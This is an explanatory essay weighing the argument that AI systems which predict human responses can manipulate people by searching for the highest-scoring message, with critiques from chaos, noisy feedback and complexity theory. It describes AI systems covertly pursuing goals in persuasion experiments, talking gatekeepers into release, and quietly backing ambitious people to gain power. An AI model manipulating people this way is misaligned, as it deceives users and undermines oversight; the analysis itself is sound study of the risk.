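# Persuasion as Prediction Plus Search: Does a Better Model of People Make a Better Manipulator?

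## The argument and the terms it uses

According to one argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a system that can predict how people respond to messages can use that ability to manipulate them. It can predict the results of many messages and then send the one with the best predicted result. If that is right, every improvement in the system's understanding of people also makes it a better manipulator, whether or not anyone trained it to manipulate.

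A charity that wants to choose between two fundraising letters would usually send each to a random half of its mailing list and count the gifts. Suppose it instead has a computer model of one past donor, which takes in the text of a letter and predicts how much that donor would give. The charity can draft a thousand letters, run them all through the model and send only the one with the highest predicted gift. It pays postage on one letter, and the donor never learns of the other 999. The procedure isn't dishonest in itself, but it does nothing to ensure that the winning letter is honest.

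### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. A person's response depends in a lawful way on the message, the person and the situation.
2. A better world-model predicts those responses better, including responses to messages that nobody has sent before.
3. Search over many candidate messages finds some with a high predicted effect.
4. What works on the model works on people.

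Therefore, proponents conclude, better world-models yield better manipulation.

A *world-model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. It need not be a separate component, and in a chatbot it may be only what the system learned from training on human writing. The *response model* is the part of the world-model that predicts how a person or group will respond to a given message. In the charity's case, the response model is the entire world-model. The *message space* is the set of all messages, or whole conversations, that the system could send. Even for short letters, this set is far too large to list, because a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10^900 strings of 300 words, nearly all of them gibberish. *Search* therefore means generating many candidate messages, scoring each with the response model and keeping the best.

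Premise 1 allows for chance. The donor may give in response to a letter one day and throw the same letter away on another, so long as some letters make a gift more likely than others. The argument depends more on Premise 2, and the second half of that premise distinguishes the argument from ordinary market testing. A charity with good records already knows which of its old letters did best, but it has no forecast for a letter that no one has written yet. Premise 3 fails if messages hardly differ in their effects, because search then can't find a letter much better than the rest. Premise 4 is harder to meet than it looks, because search selects letters with high scores, and the model gives some letters high scores by mistake.

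Proponents assume that a good enough model of people can stand in for real people. Critics reply that individual minds are hard to read, feedback on persuasion is noisy, and practice on real people is expensive.

The conclusion compares how well systems can persuade. It does not imply that a system will use this ability, or that some message could convince people of any given belief. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay that defends a strong version of the conclusion, puts the limit at getting most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted adviser because of supposed evidence. Its author does not expect such a system to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

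### The formula

In words, the system should choose the message that makes the expected response largest, given what it knows about the person and given that it sends that message. In symbols:

m* = argmax over m in M of E[ Y | x, do(m) ]

M is the message space, and x is what the system knows about the person and the situation. Y is the response, which might be pounds donated or a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. E[ ] is the expected value, the average of the possible responses weighted by their probabilities. A letter with a 10% chance of a £50 gift is worth £5, and one with a 30% chance of a £20 gift is worth £6, so the formula favours the second. "Argmax" selects the message with the largest expected value, and do(m) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, in this case sending m.

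The *persuasive effect* of a message is the average difference it makes to a belief or action, compared with a control group that did not get it. Researchers usually report it in points on a 0 to 100 scale. For one person, it is E[ Y | x, do(m) ] minus E[ Y | x, do(no message) ]. The second term does not depend on m, so the message that produces the largest expected response also has the largest effect.

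No system can compute m* itself. It has only the response model's estimate, f(m, x), and only the candidates that it happened to generate, m₁ to m_N. What it can compute is

m̂ = argmax over m₁ … m_N of f(m, x)

and the argument needs m̂ to do nearly as well as m*. That depends on how good the best of the N candidates is, which is the business of premise 3, and on how closely f follows people's actual responses, which is the business of premises 2 and 4.

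*Accuracy*, written r, is the correlation between the effects the response model f predicts for different messages and the effects those messages have. A model that doubles every effect still has an r of 1, and search over its scores still picks the right letter. A model with an r of 0 may predict the average gift exactly but be no help in choosing between letters. Noisy scores also lead to the *winner's curse*, in which the best-scoring option tends to do worse than its score. If a thousand letters would each raise £10 and the model's estimates scatter around £10, the winning letter will score well above £10 but raise only £10.

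*Personalisation* means fitting a message to what is known about one recipient. In the formula, a sender who personalises solves the problem separately for each x, while the sender of a mass mailing solves it once for the average over everyone on the list.

### Sending a message and observing one

The do( ) matters because a message that usually goes along with a response may not cause it. Say the charity has 100 wealthy supporters who each give £200 a year and 900 others who each give £10, whatever letter they get. Its staff have sent handwritten letters to 90 of the wealthy supporters and 10 of the others, and printed letters to the rest. In the records, the average gift is £181 after a handwritten letter and about £12 after a printed one. A model that learned from these records alone would recommend handwritten letters for everybody. If the charity followed that advice, the average gift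 would be £29, the same as if everybody had received a printed letter.

The £181 is the expected gift when we observe a handwritten letter, E[ Y | m ]. The £29 is the expected gift when we send one, E[ Y | do(m) ]. The two expectations agree once we condition on x, provided x contains everything that influenced both the choice of letter and the gift. Here that is wealth alone, but real persuasion usually involves more factors. People choose their newspapers, campaigns choose their targets, and an argument that turns up often in conversations where someone changed their mind may have been used mostly on people who were already close to agreeing.

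Large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind chatbots, learn mostly from observational text of this kind. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) looked for the consequences in grocery shopping, where the right answer is easy to check. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play a shopper, and varied the price of 40 products in eleven steps from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. This is a sensible guess about real shops, where prices do move together, but it is wrong for an experiment, because changing today's price cannot alter what someone paid last month. In the simulation, purchases implausibly rose with price before falling. About 1,000 real Americans who answered the same kind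 of question bought less as the price went up.

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random reduced the error for every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and over 60%. Training the small model on the survey answers helped much more. In product categories left out of the training, its average error in predicting the share of buyers fell from 0.53 to 0.13, and to 0.11 when both the training and test prompts described the randomisation. All of these models are now old, but part of the difficulty does not depend on the model. If a single prompt can stand for two questions with different answers, no model, however good, can get both right. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) attributes the same confusion to language models treating an experimental prompt as a request to describe a plausible scenario.

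None of this refutes premise 2, because the definition of a world-model already includes what will happen if the system acts. But getting better at predicting text does not guarantee getting better at predicting the effects of messages. Gui and Toubia's results suggest that the gap between the two abilities narrows considerably once a system has the right question and some experimental data, and such data come from people.

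A *simulated audience* extends the shopper experiment to groups. It consists of language models prompted or trained to answer as particular people or groups would. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another person believes and wants. A response model might use this ability to make its predictions, or it might lack the ability and have learned only which letters tend to work on whom.

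### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a wider term than manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Most recent work on AI makes a similar distinction. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that escapes scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts honest argument with influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding.

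Definitions of manipulation differ in how much weight they give to a hidden aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) says the critical feature of manipulation is the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By this definition, a chatbot that secretly works for a sponsor manipulates its users even if everything it tells them is true and relevant. Under a definition that considers only how a message works, we would have to examine the chatbot's arguments before deciding whether it was manipulative. Some messages are hard to classify under any definition. Jones and Bergen give the example of someone who supports a case with selectively chosen facts.

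The argument from prediction and search covers both persuasion and manipulation because its formula contains no term for honesty. The formula ranks messages by the response they produce, so a system following it would send a made-up emergency instead of an accurate account of the charity's work if the emergency scored higher. To reach a conclusion about manipulation in particular, the argument needs the further premise that deceptive or reason-bypassing messages often score best, or at least that they sometimes do and nobody has ruled them out. It does not require intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, on the ground that a system may do this without its designers intending it.

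Experiments seldom separate the two kinds of influence either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with the company's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and then rated the belief again. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards that themselves leaned to one side, so the measured effect is relative to slanted reading, not to receiving no information. Akbulut and colleagues call the result "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief could come from fair arguments as well as manipulative ones. They also found that how often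 the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people moved. The argument is about the size of the effect, which should not be inferred from how manipulative a conversation looks.

### Where the argument comes from

Chapter 6 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a machine take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at the task. Bostrom's social manipulation category includes both social and psychological modelling and manipulation and persuasion. A system could use these abilities to recruit human supporters, talk its gatekeepers into letting it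 out of confinement, and sway states and organisations. The list doesn't explain how modelling people would help a system manipulate them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the chapter, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that raises a more general doubt. Davis argues that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, and that the machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

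In *What worries me about AI* (2018), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described a mechanism for this. Chollet argued that because social networks both measure their users and choose what those users see, they can set up an "optimization loop for human behavior". The algorithm measures the user's response, adjusts the feed and repeats until the user expresses the desired opinion. This loop learns from real people, so it can run without premise 4, but it needs a great deal of contact with them. One of the techniques Chollet lists, however, is already prediction plus search. An algorithm identifies which content changed the views of people with a similar psychological profile, serves the content predicted to work best on the next such person, and may in the long run write that content from scratch. Chollet also thought that groups might be even easier to predict than individuals,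 because averaging removes individual quirks.

He was known for doubting the idea of superintelligence, and he did not think any of this required it. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (November 2018) quotes his remark that "current technology may well suffice", and argues in response that people are as free to limit their time on social media as their trips to the supermarket.

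In 2023, Burtell and Woodside described a working example, though only in a board game. Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private before they move. Cicero predicted what the other players intended and shaped its messages to fit, and it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people who did not know it was a machine. An earlier agent, trained only against copies of itself on a version of the game without talk, had done very badly among bots trained on human play, because its skill at the game did not make up for lacking a model of how people play. In 2024, Jones and Bergen suggested that language models could simulate parts of a population and serve as digital focus groups for testing messages.

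The shortest statement of the argument is a comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post that was online by June 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. The commenter writes that if you can simulate someone with high fidelity, you can try a number of arguments on the simulation and see which work better, which "transforms it into an optimisation problem". Alternatively, you can work out which arguments suit which types of people. Another reader objects that persuasion is often more than words. The same sentence has a different force from a large, frightening man than from a small child, and cult leaders such as Charles Manson worked through drugs and power games as much as through arguments. This objection affects what M and x have to contain, but the reader admits to having no real argument against simulating a person and trying things out, which "feels like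 it should work".

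## The case for: a model of people can stand in for people

The argument starts with how language models learn. During training, a model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 1 bit, and 90% gives about 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty.

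Training a model to predict the next word pushes it towards learning about writers. Suppose the training text includes thousands of replies to fundraising letters, half of which promise a gift and half of which decline. A model that has learned only these proportions has an average loss of 1 bit on the word that reveals the writer's decision. But suppose 90% of the replies that open warmly go on to promise a gift, and only 10% of the curt ones do. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of opening reduces its average loss on that word to 0.47 bits. It can learn the distinction from the text alone, without anyone labelling the donors.

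Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this pressure continues even after a model matches the abilities of the people who wrote the text. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a mind that had read that person's whole social media history and gave the next word a 20% probability would have to know far more about the person than making up the word requires. Likewise, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a detailed model of that person. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

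AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point against the common view that models trained on human text can't surpass the cleverest human authors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds a comparison with the brain, which, according to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, also learns by predicting its next input and builds a world-model in the process.

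Much of the text that models learn from consists of exchanges, such as a forum post and the comments below it. To predict a comment, a model has to predict how someone reacts to the post. On this view, learning to predict text includes learning a response model. This is the best support for premise 2, that better world-models predict responses better.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues partly from the claim that a GPT's training task is "harder than being an actual human". Readers mostly accepted its conclusion but disputed that step. One objected that being human has no maximum difficulty either, since cleverer people do better at it. The narrower claim that survives is that human-level ability is not enough to predict all human text, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level.

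But a reward for modelling people does not guarantee good models of them. In the example, a model gets from 1 bit to 0.47 by sorting donors into two types, and it may never learn anything about any particular donor. The text also leaves out many responses, because a donor who bins the letter writes nothing. And the model learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Those may differ from the replies that would follow if someone chose to send a message, as happened with Gui and Toubia's grocery prices.

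### Rehearsing without an audience

Human persuaders practise on people. A fundraiser who tries a clumsy appeal on a wealthy supporter may lose that supporter, who may also warn others. With a simulated supporter, the fundraiser can restart the program and try again without any real supporter having heard the failed appeal.

A real donor either reads a letter or doesn't, so nobody can directly observe its effect on her. A simulation can run both cases from the same starting point, and it can return to the fifth exchange of a conversation and try a different reply with everything before it unchanged. Simulation also saves time, since ten thousand real conversations of 20 minutes each would take one person about 83 forty-hour weeks.

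*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes a forecast by the computer engineer Wei Dai, who imagines systems that let a user enter any conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. He thinks nobody could then join a discussion without risking their values "being hijacked". The essay, which Kokotajlo labels speculation, also includes the suggestion that most people already live in such a world and protect themselves by dismissing elaborate arguments they have no trusted way to check. That defence would also work against a machine's clever arguments, but it would keep out good arguments too.

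Rehearsing on a model makes the search in premise 3 practical, because the system can score far more candidates than it could send. It doesn't support premise 4, that what works on the model works on people. If the simulated donor is a poor likeness, even ten thousand runs will reveal little about the real donor. The problem is worse in long conversations. A model that predicts each reply correctly nine times in ten will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time, although a system talking to a real person could adjust after every reply.

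### A platform that learns from its users

Chollet's loop tests messages on the users themselves, which avoids the problem of a model that resembles people poorly. In March 2018, when the public learned that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users, Chollet posted a widely shared Twitter thread. Nautilus quotes his claim that "Facebook is, in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview."

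After measuring a user's response and before adjusting the feed, the system would predict how that user will react to each available item. It would add each response to its data, so the next round would begin with a better x.

Chollet pointed out that a platform also controls who sees a user's own posts. It could show opinions it wants to encourage to people likely to approve, and unwelcome ones to opponents, whose attacks might make the user hesitate to repeat them. The user would mistake the reaction for public opinion, although the platform had chosen the audience. Chollet did not claim that platforms were doing this for political ends. Their algorithms were maximising engagement, which he thought harmful enough, since people can make false stories as outrageous as they like. He wanted users to set the objective themselves, for example by asking for a feed that taught them as much as possible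 about a subject.

The loop also avoids confusing observing a message with sending one. A platform can show an item to a random half of a group of similar users and compare the halves, which estimates E[ Y | do(m) ] directly. These records could then train a model to predict responses for people and messages the platform has not yet tried. The loop therefore also supplies data for premise 2, though it has little need of premise 4 itself.

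This does not mean the loop can move people as far as its operator wishes. The platform records clicks and posts, and people click on things they don't believe. It is also unclear whether small shifts add up. If each week's items move a user by 0.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale and every shift lasts, the user has moved about 10 points after a year. If half of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.4 points. Chollet's description is compatible with either case.

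### Weaknesses nobody has looked for

Searching for persuasive messages is worthwhile only if some of them work better than ordinary persuasion. Some proponents expect that such messages exist because the human mind evolved piecemeal for life in small groups and now operates among screens and strangers. They compare it to old software that no one has checked for security holes. One suspected weakness is that people may refuse to consider an idea once they associate it with someone they look down on. Psychologists have mostly tested one idea at a time on a few hundred people. An automated system with millions of users could try thousands of variations and concentrate on the ones that work, without needing a theory of why they do.

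Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, draws the same comparison in a 2026 newspaper article, where he calls the brain "another complex system full of vulnerabilities". He starts with Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ginis expects persuasion to improve the same way, with every gain in language and reasoning making AI more persuasive.

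People are also easier to influence because their preferences are not fully coherent. A donor may agree to give a pound a day but refuse to give £365 a year. If her preferences were coherent, a letter could change her decision only by telling her something new. Since they aren't, describing the same donation differently is enough, which gives a sender many more ways to affect her choice. The sender may also know a great deal about her, since phones, shops and social networks record what people buy, read and write. These records make x larger, so a system can look for the description that works on her in particular.

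All of this supports premise 3, and the part about records also supports premise 2. However, the comparison with software is limited because people differ from one another and change after being fooled, whereas a security hole in one copy of a program is in every copy, and the attacker knows at once whether the attack worked. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because evolution has long selected for the ability to persuade but not for skill at mathematics. The same commenter suspects this view is wrong, given how persuasive existing language models are.

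This reason is also in tension with the one from text prediction. If nobody has discovered a weakness, human writing contains no record of how people respond when it is exploited. A model trained on that writing would have to infer from other evidence how people respond to a message unlike any they have met. Its predictions are least reliable for such messages, and a high score is most likely to be a mistake.

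### Hard to find, easy to accept

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical reason why good messages might exist that people haven't found. In his model, a listener considers a set of possible worlds and gives each a probability. A fact rules out some of those worlds. A claim, E, is true in some worlds and false in others. The sender knows a collection of facts and reports a selection of them, R, and the listener discards the worlds that these facts rule out. The sender wants to know whether any selection brings the listener's probability for E up to a threshold p:

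P(E | R) = P(E and every fact in R) / P(every fact in R) ≥ p

Suppose a donor considers 18 possibilities equally likely, and a charity's well-drilling programme is a success in nine of them. The charity knows that its repair bills have tripled, that it now serves three times as many villages, and that two of its wells ran dry last summer.

| Facts the donor hears | Possibilities left | Of these, programme succeeds | Donor's probability of success |
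|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Bills | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Villages | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Dry wells | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Bills and villages | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Bills and dry wells | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Villages and dry wells | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Each fact on its own lowers the donor's confidence, because higher bills look like trouble and rapid growth looks like overreach. Together they suggest that costs per village have not changed. Only this pair gets the charity to 70%. The charity could not have found it by rating the facts separately, because each fact changes what the others mean. The number of possible selections also grows quickly, from eight with three facts to more than a billion with thirty.

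Computer scientists classify problems like this by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. No known method solves any NP-hard problem quickly in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

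Wojtowicz claims that his persuasion problem is both in NP and NP-hard. A persuasive selection of facts would then resemble a mathematical proof, which is easier to check than to find. He suggests that this explains why lawyers, politicians and advertisers put so much skilled labour into persuasion. It would also explain why people can be persuaded even when all the facts are public, since putting the facts together themselves is possible in principle but too much work.

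*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that Wojtowicz's proof of NP-hardness was wrong. The proof tried to turn exact cover, a known hard problem, into a persuasion problem. In exact cover, the solver must pick sets from a collection so that every element is in exactly one chosen set, which means no two chosen sets may overlap. Wojtowicz's construction checked only that no element belonged to all of the chosen sets at once. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass that check, although every pair overlaps.

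The construction also used a threshold of 1, meaning that the listener must become certain, and Grastien proves that this version of the problem is easy. Each reported fact can only rule out worlds, so reporting every fact rules out the most. To make the listener certain of E, the sender has to rule out every world in which E is false. If reporting every fact doesn't do that, reporting only some of them won't either. In the example, the three facts together still leave open one possibility in which the programme fails, so no choice among them can make the donor certain of its success.

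Grastien then gives a new proof that the general problem, in which the threshold can vary from case to case, is NP-hard. He also starts from exact cover. Each fact rules out some heavy worlds in which E is false and some light worlds in which it is true. The sender has to rule out all the heavy worlds, and the threshold is just high enough that if two chosen facts rule out the same heavy world, too many light worlds are lost. A selection of facts therefore succeeds if and only if it is an exact cover. The thresholds in these cases lie between 1/2 and 4/7. Grastien does not prove separately that the problem stays hard when the threshold is fixed at some other value below 1, such as 90%.

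The corrected result keeps the contrast between finding and checking, provided the sender wants to make the listener more confident but not certain. This partly supports premise 3, because there may be persuasive selections of facts that nobody has noticed. But NP-hardness applies to machines as well as people. A faster searcher can examine more selections, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly. Settling for a nearly optimal message may not help either. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) studies a related model, in which the listener knows the sender's policy for revealing information and then chooses a combination of actions. It proves that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard in that model.

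Hardness also concerns the worst cases, and everyday persuasion may be much easier. Wojtowicz gives the example of a sender who has many independent measurements and can convince a listener that their average is high by reporting only the highest ones. The model also assumes most of what proponents need to show. The sender knows exactly how the listener will respond to any selection of facts, so premises 2 and 4 hold by assumption. The listener takes the facts at face value and never asks what the sender left out. A donor who did ask might treat the charity's silence about its wells as bad news.

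### How much persuasion would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that persuasion becomes dangerous far below the level of Bostrom's superpowers, at a level a few humans have already reached. The author was answering a friend who thought there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new tricks and push back, so nobody can take over a society the way a hacker takes over a computer. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power despite such resistance. An AI system could do the same without winning over a whole nation itself. It could support several ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress, or it could win the trust of the head of an AI company, whose models already talk to almost a billion people.

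The post grants that luck played some part in these careers and that most people with such ambitions fail, but answers that a system can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But if each failed attempt also carries a 1% chance that somebody exposes the whole effort, the system succeeds before it is exposed only about half the time, however many attempts it makes. If the chance of success rises to 2%, this increases to about two-thirds, and if the chance of exposure also rises to 2%, it falls back to about half.

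The advantage a persuader gets also depends on what other people have. One commenter suggests that if AI gives everyone the same persuasive tools, more people will compete for influence and power will spread out, but that a few people could instead control the most expensive systems and use them to gain power over everyone else. We can't predict which will happen from a theory of how one system persuades one person, because the outcome depends on who has the better systems.

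The claim that a small advantage is enough doesn't support any of the four premises, but it reduces what they have to establish. The message that the search finds, m̂, only has to do better than the messages of the people and systems competing for the same audience, even if it falls well short of the best possible message, m*.

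## The case against: opaque minds, noisy feedback, costly practice

Sceptics doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a donor, or that a merely good one would do much to help a charity raise money. Few deny that a perfect model would help.

### What the sender doesn't know

A charity's data on a donor might include her past gifts, address and age. Whether she gives this week may depend on a bad night's sleep or on what a friend said about charities that morning, which no database records. David Gal, a marketing professor at the University of Illinois Chicago, argues in Fortune that people often have no preference to predict until they choose. Hardly anyone knows in advance how much extra they would pay for a slightly more attractive toaster. They work it out while shopping, partly from reviews they have only just read, so even a complete record of their past wouldn't contain the answer.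 Gal accepts that habits such as a daily latte are easy to predict, but he cites a Facebook campaign in which matching adverts to users' personalities raised sales only from about 1 to about 1.5 per 10,000 viewers.

Proponents can reply that the formula needs only the average response over everything the sender doesn't know. Suppose one letter makes the donor give £10 more on a good morning and £10 less on a bad one, a second letter gets £2 more on either, and good and bad mornings are equally common. A charity that can't see her mood should send the second letter, which gains £2. A charity that could see it would send the first letter on good mornings and the second on bad ones, and gain £6 on average. The charity that can't see her mood misses two-thirds of the possible gain, but the response model is still worth having. Hidden factors cause this loss only when they change which letter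 is best. If a bad night's sleep cuts every gift by £5, her gifts become harder to forecast, but the best letter stays the same.

Gal's point about toasters also partly supports proponents. If people form preferences from whatever they read just before choosing, then whoever supplies that reading has a lot of influence, including a chatbot they consult while shopping. This influence depends more on reaching people at that moment than on having a detailed model of them. Gal concludes that we should worry less about marketers who know exactly what we want and more about the integrity of reviews and similar information.

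### Chaos in the brain

Better records would remove some of the sender's ignorance. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, some of it would remain however clever the predictor was. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and their argument is about chaos. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially:

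uncertainty after time t = starting uncertainty × 2^(t/T)

where T is the time the uncertainty takes to double. Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk.

In a chaotic system, better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, because an uncertainty made a thousand times smaller grows back to its original size in about ten doublings. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for epileptic seizures, the clearest case of chaos in a whole human brain. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by three to five seconds.

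The evidence for chaos in healthy brains is patchier. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, and so can the retina. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the response becomes chaotic. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of the whole brain in its normal state show chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson call the strong version of their claim, that nobody could reliably predict what a particular person will do, "clearly false", but they think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable.

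AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a form of prediction plus search in which a superintelligence might emulate a person's brain, try many prompts on the copy and then use the most effective one on the person. If the relevant parts of the brain are chaotic, though, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, and the method would fail.

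This is a good objection to a perfect copy of someone's brain, but the charity's response model isn't one. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but we still know that January will be colder than July. AI Impacts suggests that the best predictions of people may come from heuristics, like those we use when we imagine ourselves in someone else's position. A language model that has learned how donors tend to reply has heuristics of roughly this kind. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, which would be a problem for the charity too, but they don't show that this happens with decisions like whether to give.

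*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to arguments of this type, objects that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make planning impossible for us, yet we do plan. The reply also points out that we can control some systems we can't predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

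AI Impacts had already considered whether a chaotic system can be controlled. Steering one requires the right kind of corrections before the uncertainty grows too large, and for a brain this could mean several inputs a second, some of them at points inside the brain that no message can reach. That rules out complete control, but not getting a donor to tick a box. Heninger notes in *You can't predict a game of pinball* that professional players score mostly by keeping the ball in the parts of the board where its motion is predictable. A persuader could likewise keep to subjects on which people react in familiar ways, but the most persuasive message may be on a subject where their reactions are hard to predict.

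### Reading about people and practising on them

Another sceptical argument, from 2026, grants that language models learn a great deal about people from text, but holds that they get almost no practice in dealing with people. A model trained on a charity's whole archive may be able to predict that donors who mention their grandchildren give more, but not what would happen if the charity began asking about grandchildren. We learn such things by trying them and seeing how the other person responds.

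Developers could supply the missing practice by paying large numbers of people to let a system try to persuade them, or they could look for a cheap substitute, such as having AI systems persuade one another. The sceptic guesses that paying people would be extremely expensive and that the substitutes would be poor, in which case even very advanced systems would still have weak social skills. The failure of Meta's earlier Diplomacy agent, which had practised only against copies of itself, gives some support to the guess about substitutes.

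A possible reply is that chatbot companies already have the data. People discuss politics and social questions with chatbots every day, and occasionally someone writes that the chatbot has changed their mind. A company could count how often this happens with each of its models and how many exchanges it takes. The users who say so will be few and unusual, and many will have been half persuaded already. But a company can assign models to users at random, much as a social network can with posts, at very little cost per conversation. A system may also need only a modest amount of practice, as the gains from survey answers in Gui and Toubia's grocery study suggest.

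The sceptic names two ways the argument could fail. General intelligence might bring good social skills without much practice. Or a system might become extremely persuasive without good social skills, for example because it knows far more than the person it is talking to.

If general intelligence is enough, premise 2 is not refuted. If knowledge is enough, AI systems may still be dangerous persuaders, but the argument from prediction and search would not explain why, because a system with a relevant fact ready for every objection can win without predicting anything about the listener. Recent evidence fits the knowledge explanation fairly well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Coached experts could match the AI only when it had to write at human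 speed and length.

### How good can a persuader get?

Most children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and after that they can't get any better at it. In chess, a small group of players beats everyone else, and computers beat them. Some sceptics argue that skills with so much room for improvement are rare and belong mostly to formal systems with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise. Persuasion has no clear rules or objective measure of success, and its results are noisy because they depend heavily on the target's circumstances. The target may also be resisting.

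These sceptics also think history contains no good examples of superhuman persuaders. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and we don't find one who did it repeatedly in different political systems. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level their success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If the sceptics are right, a system with an excellent response model might do only a little better than a good salesperson, because little more is possible.

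The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument that intelligence helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than with long-term ones. They cite Swedish data showing higher cognitive ability among doctors, judges and economists than among mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that the data may only show that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where events are chaotic, but not that the gains are close to zero.

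Critics of the low-ceiling view cite counterexamples like Lyndon Johnson, the American president whose political talent Robert Caro describes in a famous biography, but single careers can't settle the matter. If 1,000 equally talented politicians each had a 10% chance of winning each contest, about ten would win two in a row by luck and one would win three, and we would probably attribute that one's record to exceptional talent.

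Noisy feedback makes a more persuasive letter hard to find, but it doesn't limit how persuasive the letter can be. A letter that raises the chance of a gift from 10% to 11% makes no visible difference to any one donor, but it brings 10,000 extra gifts when a charity sends it to a million people.

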